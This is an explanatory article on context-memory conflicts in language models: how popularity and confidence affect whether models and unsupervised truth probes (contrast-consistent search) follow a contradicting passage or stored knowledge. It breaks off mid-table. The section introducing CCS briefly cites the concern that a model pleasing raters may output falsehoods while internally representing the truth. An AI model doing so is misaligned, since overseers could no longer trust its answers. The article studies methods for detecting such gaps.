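# How fact popularity and model confidence affect whether truth readouts follow context or memory

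## What are context answers, memory answers and label-free truth readouts?

A large language model can answer a factual question from its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns input into output, or from text in its prompt, such as a search result or a pasted document. The two sources usually agree. Some researchers study cases where they disagree to learn which source a model relies on. Other researchers try to read from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, without anyone first labeling statements as true or false. Both lines of research are relevant when the prompt and the weights disagree about a statement.

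Marie Curie is famous. Suppose that Anselm Durrow, a fictional nineteenth-century lens-maker, appears on only a handful of pages in a model's training text. The model gets the same question about each of them, first alone and then after a passage that gives a different city as the answer.

| | Marie Curie | Anselm Durrow |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is Marie Curie's birthplace? | What is Anselm Durrow's birthplace? |
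| Memory answer (no passage shown) | Warsaw | Ghent |
| Contradicting passage | A short biography calling Curie a native of Lisbon | A short biography calling Durrow a native of Porto |
| Context answer (stated by the passage) | Lisbon | Porto |

Both memory answers in the example are correct, but memory answers can be wrong. Many papers use other terms for the same things. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses "parametric knowledge" for what is in the weights and "contextual knowledge" for what is in the passage. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) calls a clash between the two a "context-memory conflict".

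### How a fact gets into the weights

The model is trained to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns a fact because it helps with prediction, not through a separate step for storing facts. For example, weights that favour "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie's birthplace is" predict the text of the many pages about Curie more accurately.

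Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a small model learned facts from synthetic biographies, which gave each invented person's birthplace, university, employer and so on in varied wording. The model first learned which answers were common overall. Its performance then plateaued while the mechanism for recall formed, and the plateau lasted longer when the data contained more people. Only then did the model learn which attributes belonged to which person. The tests used phrasings the model had never seen for that person, so a good score meant that it had learned the fact and not just memorised a sentence.

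It is less clear where the fact ends up. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), which works on one token at a time. In the usual account, attention gathers the pieces of a name together, feed-forward layers look the name up as if in a table, and later attention picks out the attribute the question is about. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the example of Michael Jordan, where a pattern representing the whole name becomes active at the word "Jordan" and the weights leading out of that pattern add facts about him.

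Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained small transformers in which the representation of the subject already contained its attributes, and the feed-forward layer only selected the right one. When they gave the subjects suitable new representations, the same layer handled an entirely new set of facts without retraining. That work mostly used synthetic data, but Augenstein also doubts that feed-forward neurons hold most of a model's knowledge, because her group could remove most of the ones they examined without changing the model's predictions much. On either account, recall starts from the subject's name, so there is some reason to expect trouble with a name like Durrow's that appeared rarely in the model's training data.

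Counts of how often facts appear in training text mostly support this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the OLMo model through six stages of training and found that the chance of correct recall rose roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. But *LMEnt* (2025), which presents a toolkit for tracing facts from training text into models, reports that models forgot some facts that had appeared over a thousand times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer.

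### Asking without a passage

Researchers find a model's memory answer by asking the question with nothing else in the prompt. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that scores each subject's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. They asked each model for an answer with supporting background and excluded cases where it replied that it didn't know.

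The researchers kept the wrong answers, reasoning that a wrong answer is also in the weights. Such answers are common. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, got nearly half of PopQA wrong. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, one model named Martin Ransohoff. The producer was Otto Preminger, so the passage that contradicted the model was accurate. An experiment that treats following memory as the same thing as being right will misread such cases.

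A single closed-book reply can also be nearly random. Xie and colleagues therefore gave each model its own background text and asked again. Between 2% and 17% of the PopQA answers changed, depending on the model, and they dropped those questions. *Task Matters* (2025) instead counts an answer only if the model gives it under every wording of the prompt and rejects the alternatives.

These checks matter most for obscure subjects. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, asked 31 models for facts without showing them a passage, and found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. When such a model repeats the author named in a passage, it is not overriding a remembered answer. If a model has no stable answer about Durrow, its answer of "Porto" shows that it can read the passage but gives little evidence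 of how it weighs memory against context.

### Making a passage that disagrees

The simplest contradicting passage is one false sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues used a template from earlier work to put a line such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital.

For entity substitution, Longpre and colleagues took a real passage containing the answer to a question and replaced every occurrence of the answer with another name. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The replacement can be of the same type (a place for a place), of a deliberately wrong type, or of a chosen popularity. Human graders found 84% of ordinary same-type swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages and 16% of the wrong-type swaps.

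However, swapping the answer in a passage leaves other details that point to the original. Replacing "Warsaw" with "Lisbon" throughout a real biography of Curie, for example, leaves in the references to her Polish schooling and relatives. Xie and colleagues suspected that such details explained why models in earlier studies kept giving their memory answers. They had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch in support of the false answer, and used a second model to check that the passage supported it. Models that had mostly kept their memory answers when given swapped passages mostly gave the false answer when given the ones ChatGPT wrote.

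Fouilhé and colleagues saw the same tendency when they replaced their single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The probability of the context answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. So a figure for how often a model "follows the context" means little unless the kind of passage is also reported.

### Activations, layers and linear probes

A truth readout can use a model's internal activations instead of its outputs. A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers that a transformer holds for that token after that layer, usually several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. Attention can bring information from all the earlier text into the last token of a sentence, so researchers usually treat the activation there as the model's summary of the text so far.

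A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes an activation as its input. It multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w the list of probe weights and b the constant. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. An activation of (1.5, 0.5) then totals 2.5 and gets a probability of 0.92, while (−1, 1) totals −3 and gets 0.05. We can picture w as an arrow in the space of activations, with the probe measuring how far along it each activation lies. If true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, the arrow is a truth direction.

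*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes for neural networks generally. Researchers usually fit a truth probe using labels. People mark a few hundred or a few thousand statements as true or false, and an optimiser finds the w that best separates them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method, applying logistic regression to the final token at one layer, with 70% of the statements for fitting and the rest for testing. Accuracy depends on the layer, and in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) it peaked in the middle layers of every model.

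A readout's accuracy also depends on which token it is taken from. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared true and false sentences that differed in one word near the end. When a full stop followed that word, both sentences ended on the same token, and a readout taken there before the first layer could do no better than chance. Without the full stop, the readout did slightly better than chance because it picked up the answer word itself, though the model had not yet computed anything. A probe meant to judge "Warsaw" against "Lisbon" can also respond to the words themselves rather than to which answer is true.

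### Contrast-consistent search

Labels have to come from someone who knows the answers. Such a person is easy to find for a fact about Curie but hard to find for a subtle claim in a field where the model outperforms its checkers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters can't spot. In both cases the model might represent the truth internally and still output something else. The paper proposes contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction using only the logical fact that exactly one of a claim and its denial is true.

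The experimenter first builds contrast pairs, in which each question appears twice, once with each answer. For Curie, one version reads "Is Marie Curie's birthplace Warsaw? Yes" and the other "Is Marie Curie's birthplace Warsaw? No". To study a conflict, the experimenter puts the Lisbon biography before both versions. The experimenter then runs the model on each version and records the activation of the last token.

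The two versions differ in truth, but they also differ in a way that isn't useful, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues next normalise the activations to remove the constant offset between these two words. They compute the average activation of all the "Yes" versions and subtract it from each of them, then do the same separately for the "No" versions. The results are called x+ and x−.

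Then an optimiser fits a linear probe p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b) by making the following quantity, the loss, as small as it can on average over all pairs:

(1 − p(x+) − p(x−))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. On its own it would accept a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The confidence term, the part with "min", rules that out by requiring one of the two probabilities to be near zero. A few values show how they combine:

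| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The confidence term does more than its intended purpose of stopping the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. When Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed it in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* and blocked that solution by other means, accuracy still fell to between 58% and 77% on five datasets where full CCS scored 87% or more. They argue that the term steers the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot, and that truth is often one of those directions when the data consist of contrast pairs.

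Burns and colleagues score a new question by averaging two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and comparing the average with 0.5.

CCS sorts answers into two groups but does not determine which group is the true one, because the rows for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same loss. Burns and colleagues mostly handled this by reporting whichever assignment scored better on the test set, which requires labels. They also sketched a method that needs no labels. If two claims fall in opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that the "or" statement falls in is therefore the true one, provided that the model handles "and" and "or" properly. In practice, researchers tend to use a few labels to choose between the groups, so methods called "label-free"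 usually still need labels for this one decision.

Reversing that decision reverses every verdict. A readout that picked Warsaw for Curie and Porto for Durrow would instead pick Lisbon and Ghent. It would still treat the famous and the obscure subject differently, but it would now follow context for Curie and memory for Durrow.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets on models from 2022. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%. Accuracy also varies widely between datasets. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 random starts on a later model, Llama-2-7b, and got 99% every time on statements about cities but 54%, hardly better than guessing, on a test of whether one sentence implies another.

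One label-free method related to CCS takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and uses the main axis along which those differences vary. Vicidomini proves that this axis is the same whichever member of each pair is true. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents another, which searches for a set of true/false labels that contain no contradictions and that the model can predict from one another. This method does not use activations. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested CCS, the main-axis method and a less compute-intensive prompting method related to Wen and colleagues' search, among others, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. None was reliable, and most tended to pick out whatever feature was most prominent in the data, such as a statement's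 political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual correctness.

When a passage in the prompt contradicts the model's memory, "true" can mean true according to the weights or true according to the passage, and the CCS loss can be low for either. Many models output the memory answer more often for well-known subjects. A readout taken from the activations might do the same, or it might follow one source regardless of popularity. One can test this by putting the Lisbon biography before the Curie pair and the Porto biography before the Durrow pair, adding many more pairs of both kinds, then fitting the probe and fixing its sign. The test shows which of the two answers the readout scores as true and whether that depends on how popular the subject is.

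## Do well-known facts resist contradicting passages more than obscure ones?

Well-known facts resist contradicting passages more than obscure ones do in most of the models researchers have tested. But the size of the effect varies from nothing to more than 60 percentage points, and rewording the question can change a model's answers more than popularity does. Part of the effect may come from obscure facts that the models never learned.

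### How researchers estimate popularity

The ideal measure of fact popularity for Curie and Durrow would be how often the training text connected each of them with a birthplace. Most developers don't release their training text, so researchers use indirect measures.

PopQA uses Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a subject appears in training text. Mallen, Asai and colleagues explain in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) that counting mentions directly means linking names to the right subjects across billions of tokens, while page views are much easier to get. Models tended to answer correctly more often about subjects with more page views. The correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of page views was roughly 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model tested and 0.1 for the small GPT-Neo 1.3B. Questions about which country something belongs to showed no trend, apparently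 because models could often guess from the name.

Page views measure what readers look up, which may differ from what the training text mentions. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the two for OLMo, a model with open training data. They counted mentions across all 7.4 trillion training tokens for 2,000 subjects, made up of the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned from each of five samples (people, places, organisations, artworks and products). The rank correlation between mentions and page views (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones) averaged 0.76. This figure is inflated because the selection leaves out subjects in the middle of the range. A measure that put every subject in the correct half and ordered each half at random would score 0.75. Among the least mentioned subjects alone,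 the correlation averaged 0.10, and for people and places it was about zero. Page views can therefore separate well-known subjects from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure subjects is mentioned less.

Word-frequency scores are another option. Fouilhé and colleagues looked up each country's name in a software package that gives the logarithm of a word's frequency in a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and news. This method is easy to reproduce and works the same way for open and closed models. But it counts strings of letters, so the score for "Georgia" includes mentions of the American state, and the score for "Turkey" includes mentions of the bird. The mix of text may also differ from the model's training data.

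The closest measure of how often a model has seen a fact is a count from its own training text. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) reports counts of country names, capital names and documents containing both in the Pile, the 210 million documents used to train the Pythia models. Even the count of documents containing both is imperfect, since a page can mention Poland and Warsaw without saying that Warsaw is the capital. Counting also takes a lot of computing. Mozafari and colleagues needed a week on 16 large machines to index OLMo's data.

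### Experiments from 2021 to 2024

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the T5 model to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. Among replies that gave either the original answer or the substitute, 29.5% gave the original for questions from the fine-tuning data, compared with 1.5% for new questions whose answers never appeared in that data. For the fine-tuning questions, this share also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to 50% or more at 11 billion.

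This fits the idea that exposure makes a fact harder to override. But the exposure here came from fine-tuning on the same questions or answers, and the comparison didn't sort questions by how famous their subjects were.

Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave nearly 63,000 prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the country's real capital. The Pythia and GPT-2 models answered from memory instead of following the prompt more often for countries that appear more often in the Pile. Larger models answered from memory more often overall. As models grew, the preference for memory appeared first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones.

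They also traced part of this to a single attention head, one of several units in the attention part of each layer, which pushed Pythia-1.4B strongly towards the memory answer. When they reversed and shrank the head's contribution, context answers rose from 26% to 86% and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. After that change, a country's frequency no longer made a difference, so popularity seems to act through the strength of recall in this model. But the head mostly promoted geographical words, and the same change failed on a broader set of facts, so it probably doesn't control the choice between memory and context in general.

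Both experiments count which answer comes out. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead measured how far passages shift the model's probabilities for all possible answers. Their susceptibility score for a question about a given subject is:

χ = Σ_c p(c) Σ_a p(a | c) log [ p(a | c) / p(a) ]

Here c runs over passages and a over answers. The probability of answer a after passage c is p(a | c), and p(a) is the average of that probability over all the passages. If the answer is the same whatever the passage, the score is zero. The more the passage determines the answer, the higher the score. (In information theory this is the mutual information between passage and answer.)

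A model might see one of two equally likely passages about Curie, one naming Warsaw and the other Lisbon. If it answers "Warsaw" with probability 1 after the Warsaw passage and 0.8 after the Lisbon passage, the score is 0.07. If, for Durrow, it answers "Ghent" with probability 1 after a Ghent passage and 0.1 after the Porto passage, the score is 0.53, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equally likely passages.

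Du and colleagues computed the susceptibility score for 122 kinds of question, each with 50 real subjects and 50 invented ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the real subjects were significantly less susceptible for 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The difference tended to grow with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Across real subjects, susceptibility had a weak rank correlation (−0.23) with how often the subject and answer appeared within 50 words of each other in the Pile. The pattern was clearer at the extremes, where rare subjects had both high and low scores but very frequent ones seldom had high scores.

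These scores are a limited measure of resistance to contradiction because each subject appeared in only 6 of the 600 passages for its kind of question. The scores mostly reflect how much passages about other subjects affect the answer, with a small contribution from passages that make a claim about the subject itself.

### Does it matter how famous the false answer is?

A passage that contradicts a fact can replace the true answer with a well-known one or an obscure one. For example, it could move Curie's birthplace to Lisbon or to a small village. The early papers do report opposite results on whether models resist a passage more when the replacement is well known.

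Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answer was a person and replaced that person in the passage with someone from one of five popularity bands, measured by Wikipedia page views. T5 gave the substitute as its answer more often when the substitute was more popular. This held for questions from the fine-tuning data and for new questions whose answers appeared in that data. For other new questions, the substitute's popularity predicted T5's answer less well.

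Yu and colleagues found that a city named in the passage was less likely to override the memory answer if the city was more frequent, regardless of how frequent the country was. For example, Pythia was more likely to answer with the passage's city when it was Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than when it was Beijing.

The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. T5 had learned from fine-tuning that the answer is usually in the passage, and a famous name may be easier to produce. In the capitals test, every false answer is the true capital of another country. "The capital of Poland is Beijing" therefore conflicts with the model's memory of both Poland and China, and the second conflict is presumably stronger for Beijing than for Palikir. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. In an experiment on popularity, it would help to match the false answers across famous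 and obscure subjects, because the popularity of those answers can push the result in either direction.

### World capitals in 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on a much wider range of models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They tested Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3, including versions from before and after post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They used 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries. They let each model write up to ten tokens, checked whether the true capital or the false one appeared, and sorted the results into ten equal groups by the frequency of the country's name.

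A model counted as showing the pattern if the rank correlation between frequency and memory answers was at least 0.3, and if the most frequent tenth of countries got at least 5 percentage points more memory answers than the rarest tenth. Of the 31 models, 17 showed the pattern, seven showed it weakly, and the other seven showed no trend or a very slight reverse one. The table gives the share of memory answers for some of the clearest cases with and without the pattern. "Base" marks a model before post-training.

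| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, is among those without the pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 models may have learned even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency stopped mattering, since they were trained on a reported 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. Another possibility they raise is that the word-frequency scores poorly reflect Qwen's unpublished training data.

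Neither firm storage nor poor frequency scores easily explains the results for the smaller Qwen3 models. Qwen3-Base-4B reportedly saw the same amount of text as the larger ones, yet the same frequency scores give it one of the steepest gradients. Firm storage could explain this only if it depends on the model's size as well as its data, and if the frequency scores are poor, it is odd that they work so well for this model.

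Qwen3-14B may show no effect of popularity simply because it gave the memory answer at most 2.4% of the time in any group, which leaves almost no room for a difference. Qwen3-32B has little room either. But Qwen3-Base-14B gave memory answers between 21% and 32% of the time across the ten groups and still showed no trend with popularity, so it is the best evidence that the pattern can really be absent.

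The near-zero figure for Qwen3-14B also depends heavily on the wording of the question. The main experiment used a "Q: ... A:" format. When the researchers instead had the models complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B went from 0% memory answers to 95%, and Qwen3-32B also reached 95%. Across all 31 models, switching between five wordings moved the share of memory answers by as little as 7 points in one GPT-2 model and by more than 80 in many newer ones. By comparison, the largest gap between rare and frequent countries was 64 points. The table therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-14B always follows its context, and nobody knows whether its popularity gradient would reappear under a wording that left its share of memory answers between 0% and 95%.

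Repetition and post-training also had large effects. Stating the false capital twice instead of once made every Pythia model give the context answer at least 85% of the time. Post-training raised the rate of memory answers on capitals by 41 points on average in the Ministral-3 Instruct models and lowered it by 10 in Qwen3. A popularity effect measured with one prompt on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect for other prompts or models.

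### When the model answers first

The models in the capitals test were mostly small, and all of them had to continue raw text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five larger chat models on 450 PopQA questions, split by monthly page views into three bands of 150: obscure (27 to 373), middle (379 to 2,864) and famous (2,893 to 492,490). Each contradicting passage was a single confident sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a little-known film that Gus Trikonis directed.

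In one condition, the model saw the false sentence and then the question. In another, the model first answered the question without the sentence, and its answer stayed in the conversation as an earlier turn. The next message contained a statement that another source disagreed, the false sentence and the question again. The table shows how often each model gave the context answer.

| Model | Passage simply shown: obscure | Passage simply shown: famous | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: famous |
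|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the passage was simply shown, four of the five models accepted nearly everything, and popularity made almost no difference. Llama was the exception. Once the models had given their own answers, all except Gemini showed a clear gradient of 21 to 31 points. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's figure for famous facts, but in its results table that is the figure for obscure ones.)

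Even for famous subjects, most models followed the passage more than half the time. Only DeepSeek fell below half, and about a quarter of its replies in this condition gave neither the passage's answer nor the one from memory. High rates of accepting the passage are common on PopQA. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), which covers ten languages, reports that models kept their answers from memory 13.4% of the time on average when a passage contradicted them.

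Jeripity Venkata also fitted a logistic regression for each model, using exact page views instead of three bands. The regression predicts the odds of following the passage, which are the probability that the model follows it divided by the probability that it keeps its memory answer. Llama's coefficient was −0.445 for each unit of the logarithm of page views. If the logarithm is natural, which fits the percentages in the table, ten times as many page views multiplies the odds by about 0.36 (e^(−0.445 × 2.3)).

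If Llama follows the passage 84.6% of the time for a subject with 100 views a month, the odds are 0.846/0.154, or about 5.5. They fall to 2.0 at 1,000 views, a probability of 66%, and to 0.71 at 10,000 views, a probability of 42%. The coefficients for Claude, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were slightly smaller in magnitude, between −0.38 and −0.39. Gemini had the largest, at −0.50, but it kept its own answer so rarely that the estimate is very uncertain, and Jeripity Venkata treats it as only suggestive.

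It isn't clear why answering first matters so much. The two-turn prompt puts the memory answer into the conversation alongside the passage's answer, but that can't be the whole reason. When a single message told the model "You said" followed by its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the passage about 99% of the time in both the obscure and famous bands, though Llama's rates already differed widely between the bands, at 82.0% against 52.7%. The two-turn prompt also warned that the new source disagreed, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that warning from the effect of the model's own earlier turn. Reusing this set-up with a truth readout creates a further problem, because a readout that favours the memory answer might only be detecting that answer in the earlier turn.

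Explicit instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, and they followed it almost every time in every band. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed it far less, and all five models followed it less for famous items than for obscure ones. Llama still gave the context answer for 55.9% of obscure items and 27.3% of famous ones. Claude did so for 11.8% of obscure items and no famous ones, but each band had only 33 or 34 items, so Claude's gap is just four questions.

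Familiarity can also affect how well a model uses a document without making it repeat its memory answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure the same. All nine models they tested got worse at reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, but only 1% to 3% of their wrong answers were the ones from the real article. Unlike the Lisbon biography, these documents had every name replaced, which also removes the cue that would prompt the memory answer. When only some of the names were replaced, accuracy was lowest at around half and partly recovered when everything was invented. Documents that mix real and invented details are closer to a contradicting passage, and they seem to be harder for models to read than fully invented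 ones.

### Facts the model never learned

The main weakness in the PopQA evidence is that the questions about obscure facts include many the model can't answer, so missing knowledge can look like weak resistance to contradicting passages.

This affects many questions. Mallen and colleagues found that three models, ranging from 6 billion to roughly 175 billion parameters, correctly answered only 15% to 19% of the 4,000 least popular PopQA items. Recent models still have large gaps. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata. It reports that GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts for the least popular group of subjects and 39% for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout recalled under 10% in every group.

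In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the models' accuracy without a passage ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5. The analysis kept the wrong answers and treated them as memory answers. Some are probably stable false beliefs, but others must be guesses. For the single-message "You said" condition, the paper splits the results by whether the model's first answer was right. Llama followed the passage 83.0% of the time when its first answer was wrong and 56.6% when it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference, though three of them followed nearly every passage anyway.

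Missing knowledge could plausibly account for about half of Llama's gradient. If popularity had no effect of its own, and Llama knew 20% of the obscure answers and 80% of the famous ones (shares invented for this example), it would follow the passage on 78% of the obscure questions and 62% of the famous ones. That is a gap of 16 points, compared with a measured gap of 29 points in that condition. A larger difference in knowledge would explain more of the measured gap. The regressions don't establish how much missing knowledge contributes, because popularity is their only predictor. Jeripity Venkata says future analyses should include the correctness of the first answer and the popularity of the false answer.

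Implausible passages may also add to the gradient. The false answers were drawn at random from entities with the same role, so one sentence made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, to John Farrow, a film director who had died decades earlier. A model can reject such claims using general knowledge about a famous subject, even if its memory of the particular fact is weak. For an obscure film, it may not have learned even the decade. Such claims account for only a minority of the 60 items on which Llama resisted the simply shown passage. Llama had answered most of the 60 correctly without a passage. When Jeripity Venkata removed all of them, the two-turn gradient shrank but remained significant.

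Missing knowledge affects the capitals experiment less. When the prompt had no contradicting sentence, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named at least 85% of capitals correctly. The capitals they didn't know probably belong mostly to the rarest countries, which might explain results like those of Ministral-3 Instruct 14B. That model gave memory answers for 63% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and for 80% or more in each of the other groups, with no steady rise across those groups.

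Missing knowledge can't easily explain the results for Pythia-12B, however. Its share of memory answers rose from 38% for the fifth group of countries to 74.5% for the tenth, although it should know nearly all the capitals in both. At least in this model and others like it, known facts seem to resist contradicting passages more when their subjects are more common. Popularity is presumably a proxy for how firmly the model holds a fact, which the model's own probabilities before it sees the passage might measure better.

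## Does the model's confidence predict resistance better than popularity does?

Confidence probably predicts resistance better than popularity does, but the evidence is indirect. In experiments that recorded answer probabilities, models followed a contradicting source less often when they had given their own first answer a high probability, but those experiments did not measure popularity. In one experiment that measured both popularity and uncertainty before the models read the passage, neither predicted resistance well, though the models knew only about a tenth of the answers. In another, a model's stated confidence predicted resistance better than popularity did among obscure subjects, but the models stated their confidence after reading the passage.

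### How researchers measure confidence

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability of the memory answer. The experimenter asks the question with no passage and records the probability the model gives each token of its answer. Multiplying these probabilities would make long answers look less confident than short ones, so researchers often average them instead, as *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) does.

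Another measure is agreement across samples. The experimenter asks the same question perhaps ten times, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and counts how many match the most common answer. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "Ghent" and "the city of Ghent". In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers share a group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. The entropy is then

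H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If all ten answers about Curie are "Warsaw", H is 0. If the answers about Durrow are five of "Ghent", three of "Bruges" and two of "Antwerp", H is 1.03. The highest possible value for ten answers is 2.30.

The experimenter can also ask the model to rate its own confidence, for example from 0 to 100. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant called P(True), in which the experimenter shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence score.

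These measures can disagree even when they all work as intended. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Ghent" and "the city of Ghent" gives each wording only 0.5, but its semantic entropy is 0. Ten samples also can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999. The model generates a stated rating as text, so the rating depends on how the model has learned to talk about confidence.

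*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several measures of confidence in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, using factual and mathematical questions. The models' stated confidence ratings had almost no correlation (0.086) with sampling agreement and internal probes, which agreed moderately with each other in most cases. The 0-to-100 rating also had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with a five-point verbal scale, partly because 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher.

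Stated confidence ratings did better in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which used classification tasks and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The ratings correlated positively with token probabilities in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt, but their correlation with entropy was weaker and often had the wrong sign.

Measures of model confidence agree best when confidence is very high. *When to Trust Context* (2025) compared five models' confidence in a single answer with how reliably they recalled the fact across samples. Confidence scores of 0.95 or more nearly always went with reliable recall, but below 0.70 the two measures matched poorly. So a fact like Curie's birthplace should count as firmly held on most measures, but the ranking of obscure facts may depend on the measure used.

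### A simple model of updating

Bayes's rule suggests a simple account of what a passage does to an answer:

log-odds after = log-odds before − W

The log-odds before the passage are ln(P(memory answer) / P(context answer)), with both probabilities measured without the passage. W is the weight the model gives to the passage. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same kind of equation to describe how examples in a prompt change a model's behaviour.

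For one-token answers, the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference behaves like a measure of evidence. In three visual tasks and one memory task, answers were more accurate when the difference was larger, even among questions of equal difficulty. This gives some support for treating log-odds as the quantity a passage has to overcome to change the model's answer.

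The next table applies the equation to Curie and Durrow with invented probabilities. The last three rows give the chance that the model still picks the memory answer over the context answer.

| | Curie | Durrow |
|---|---|---|
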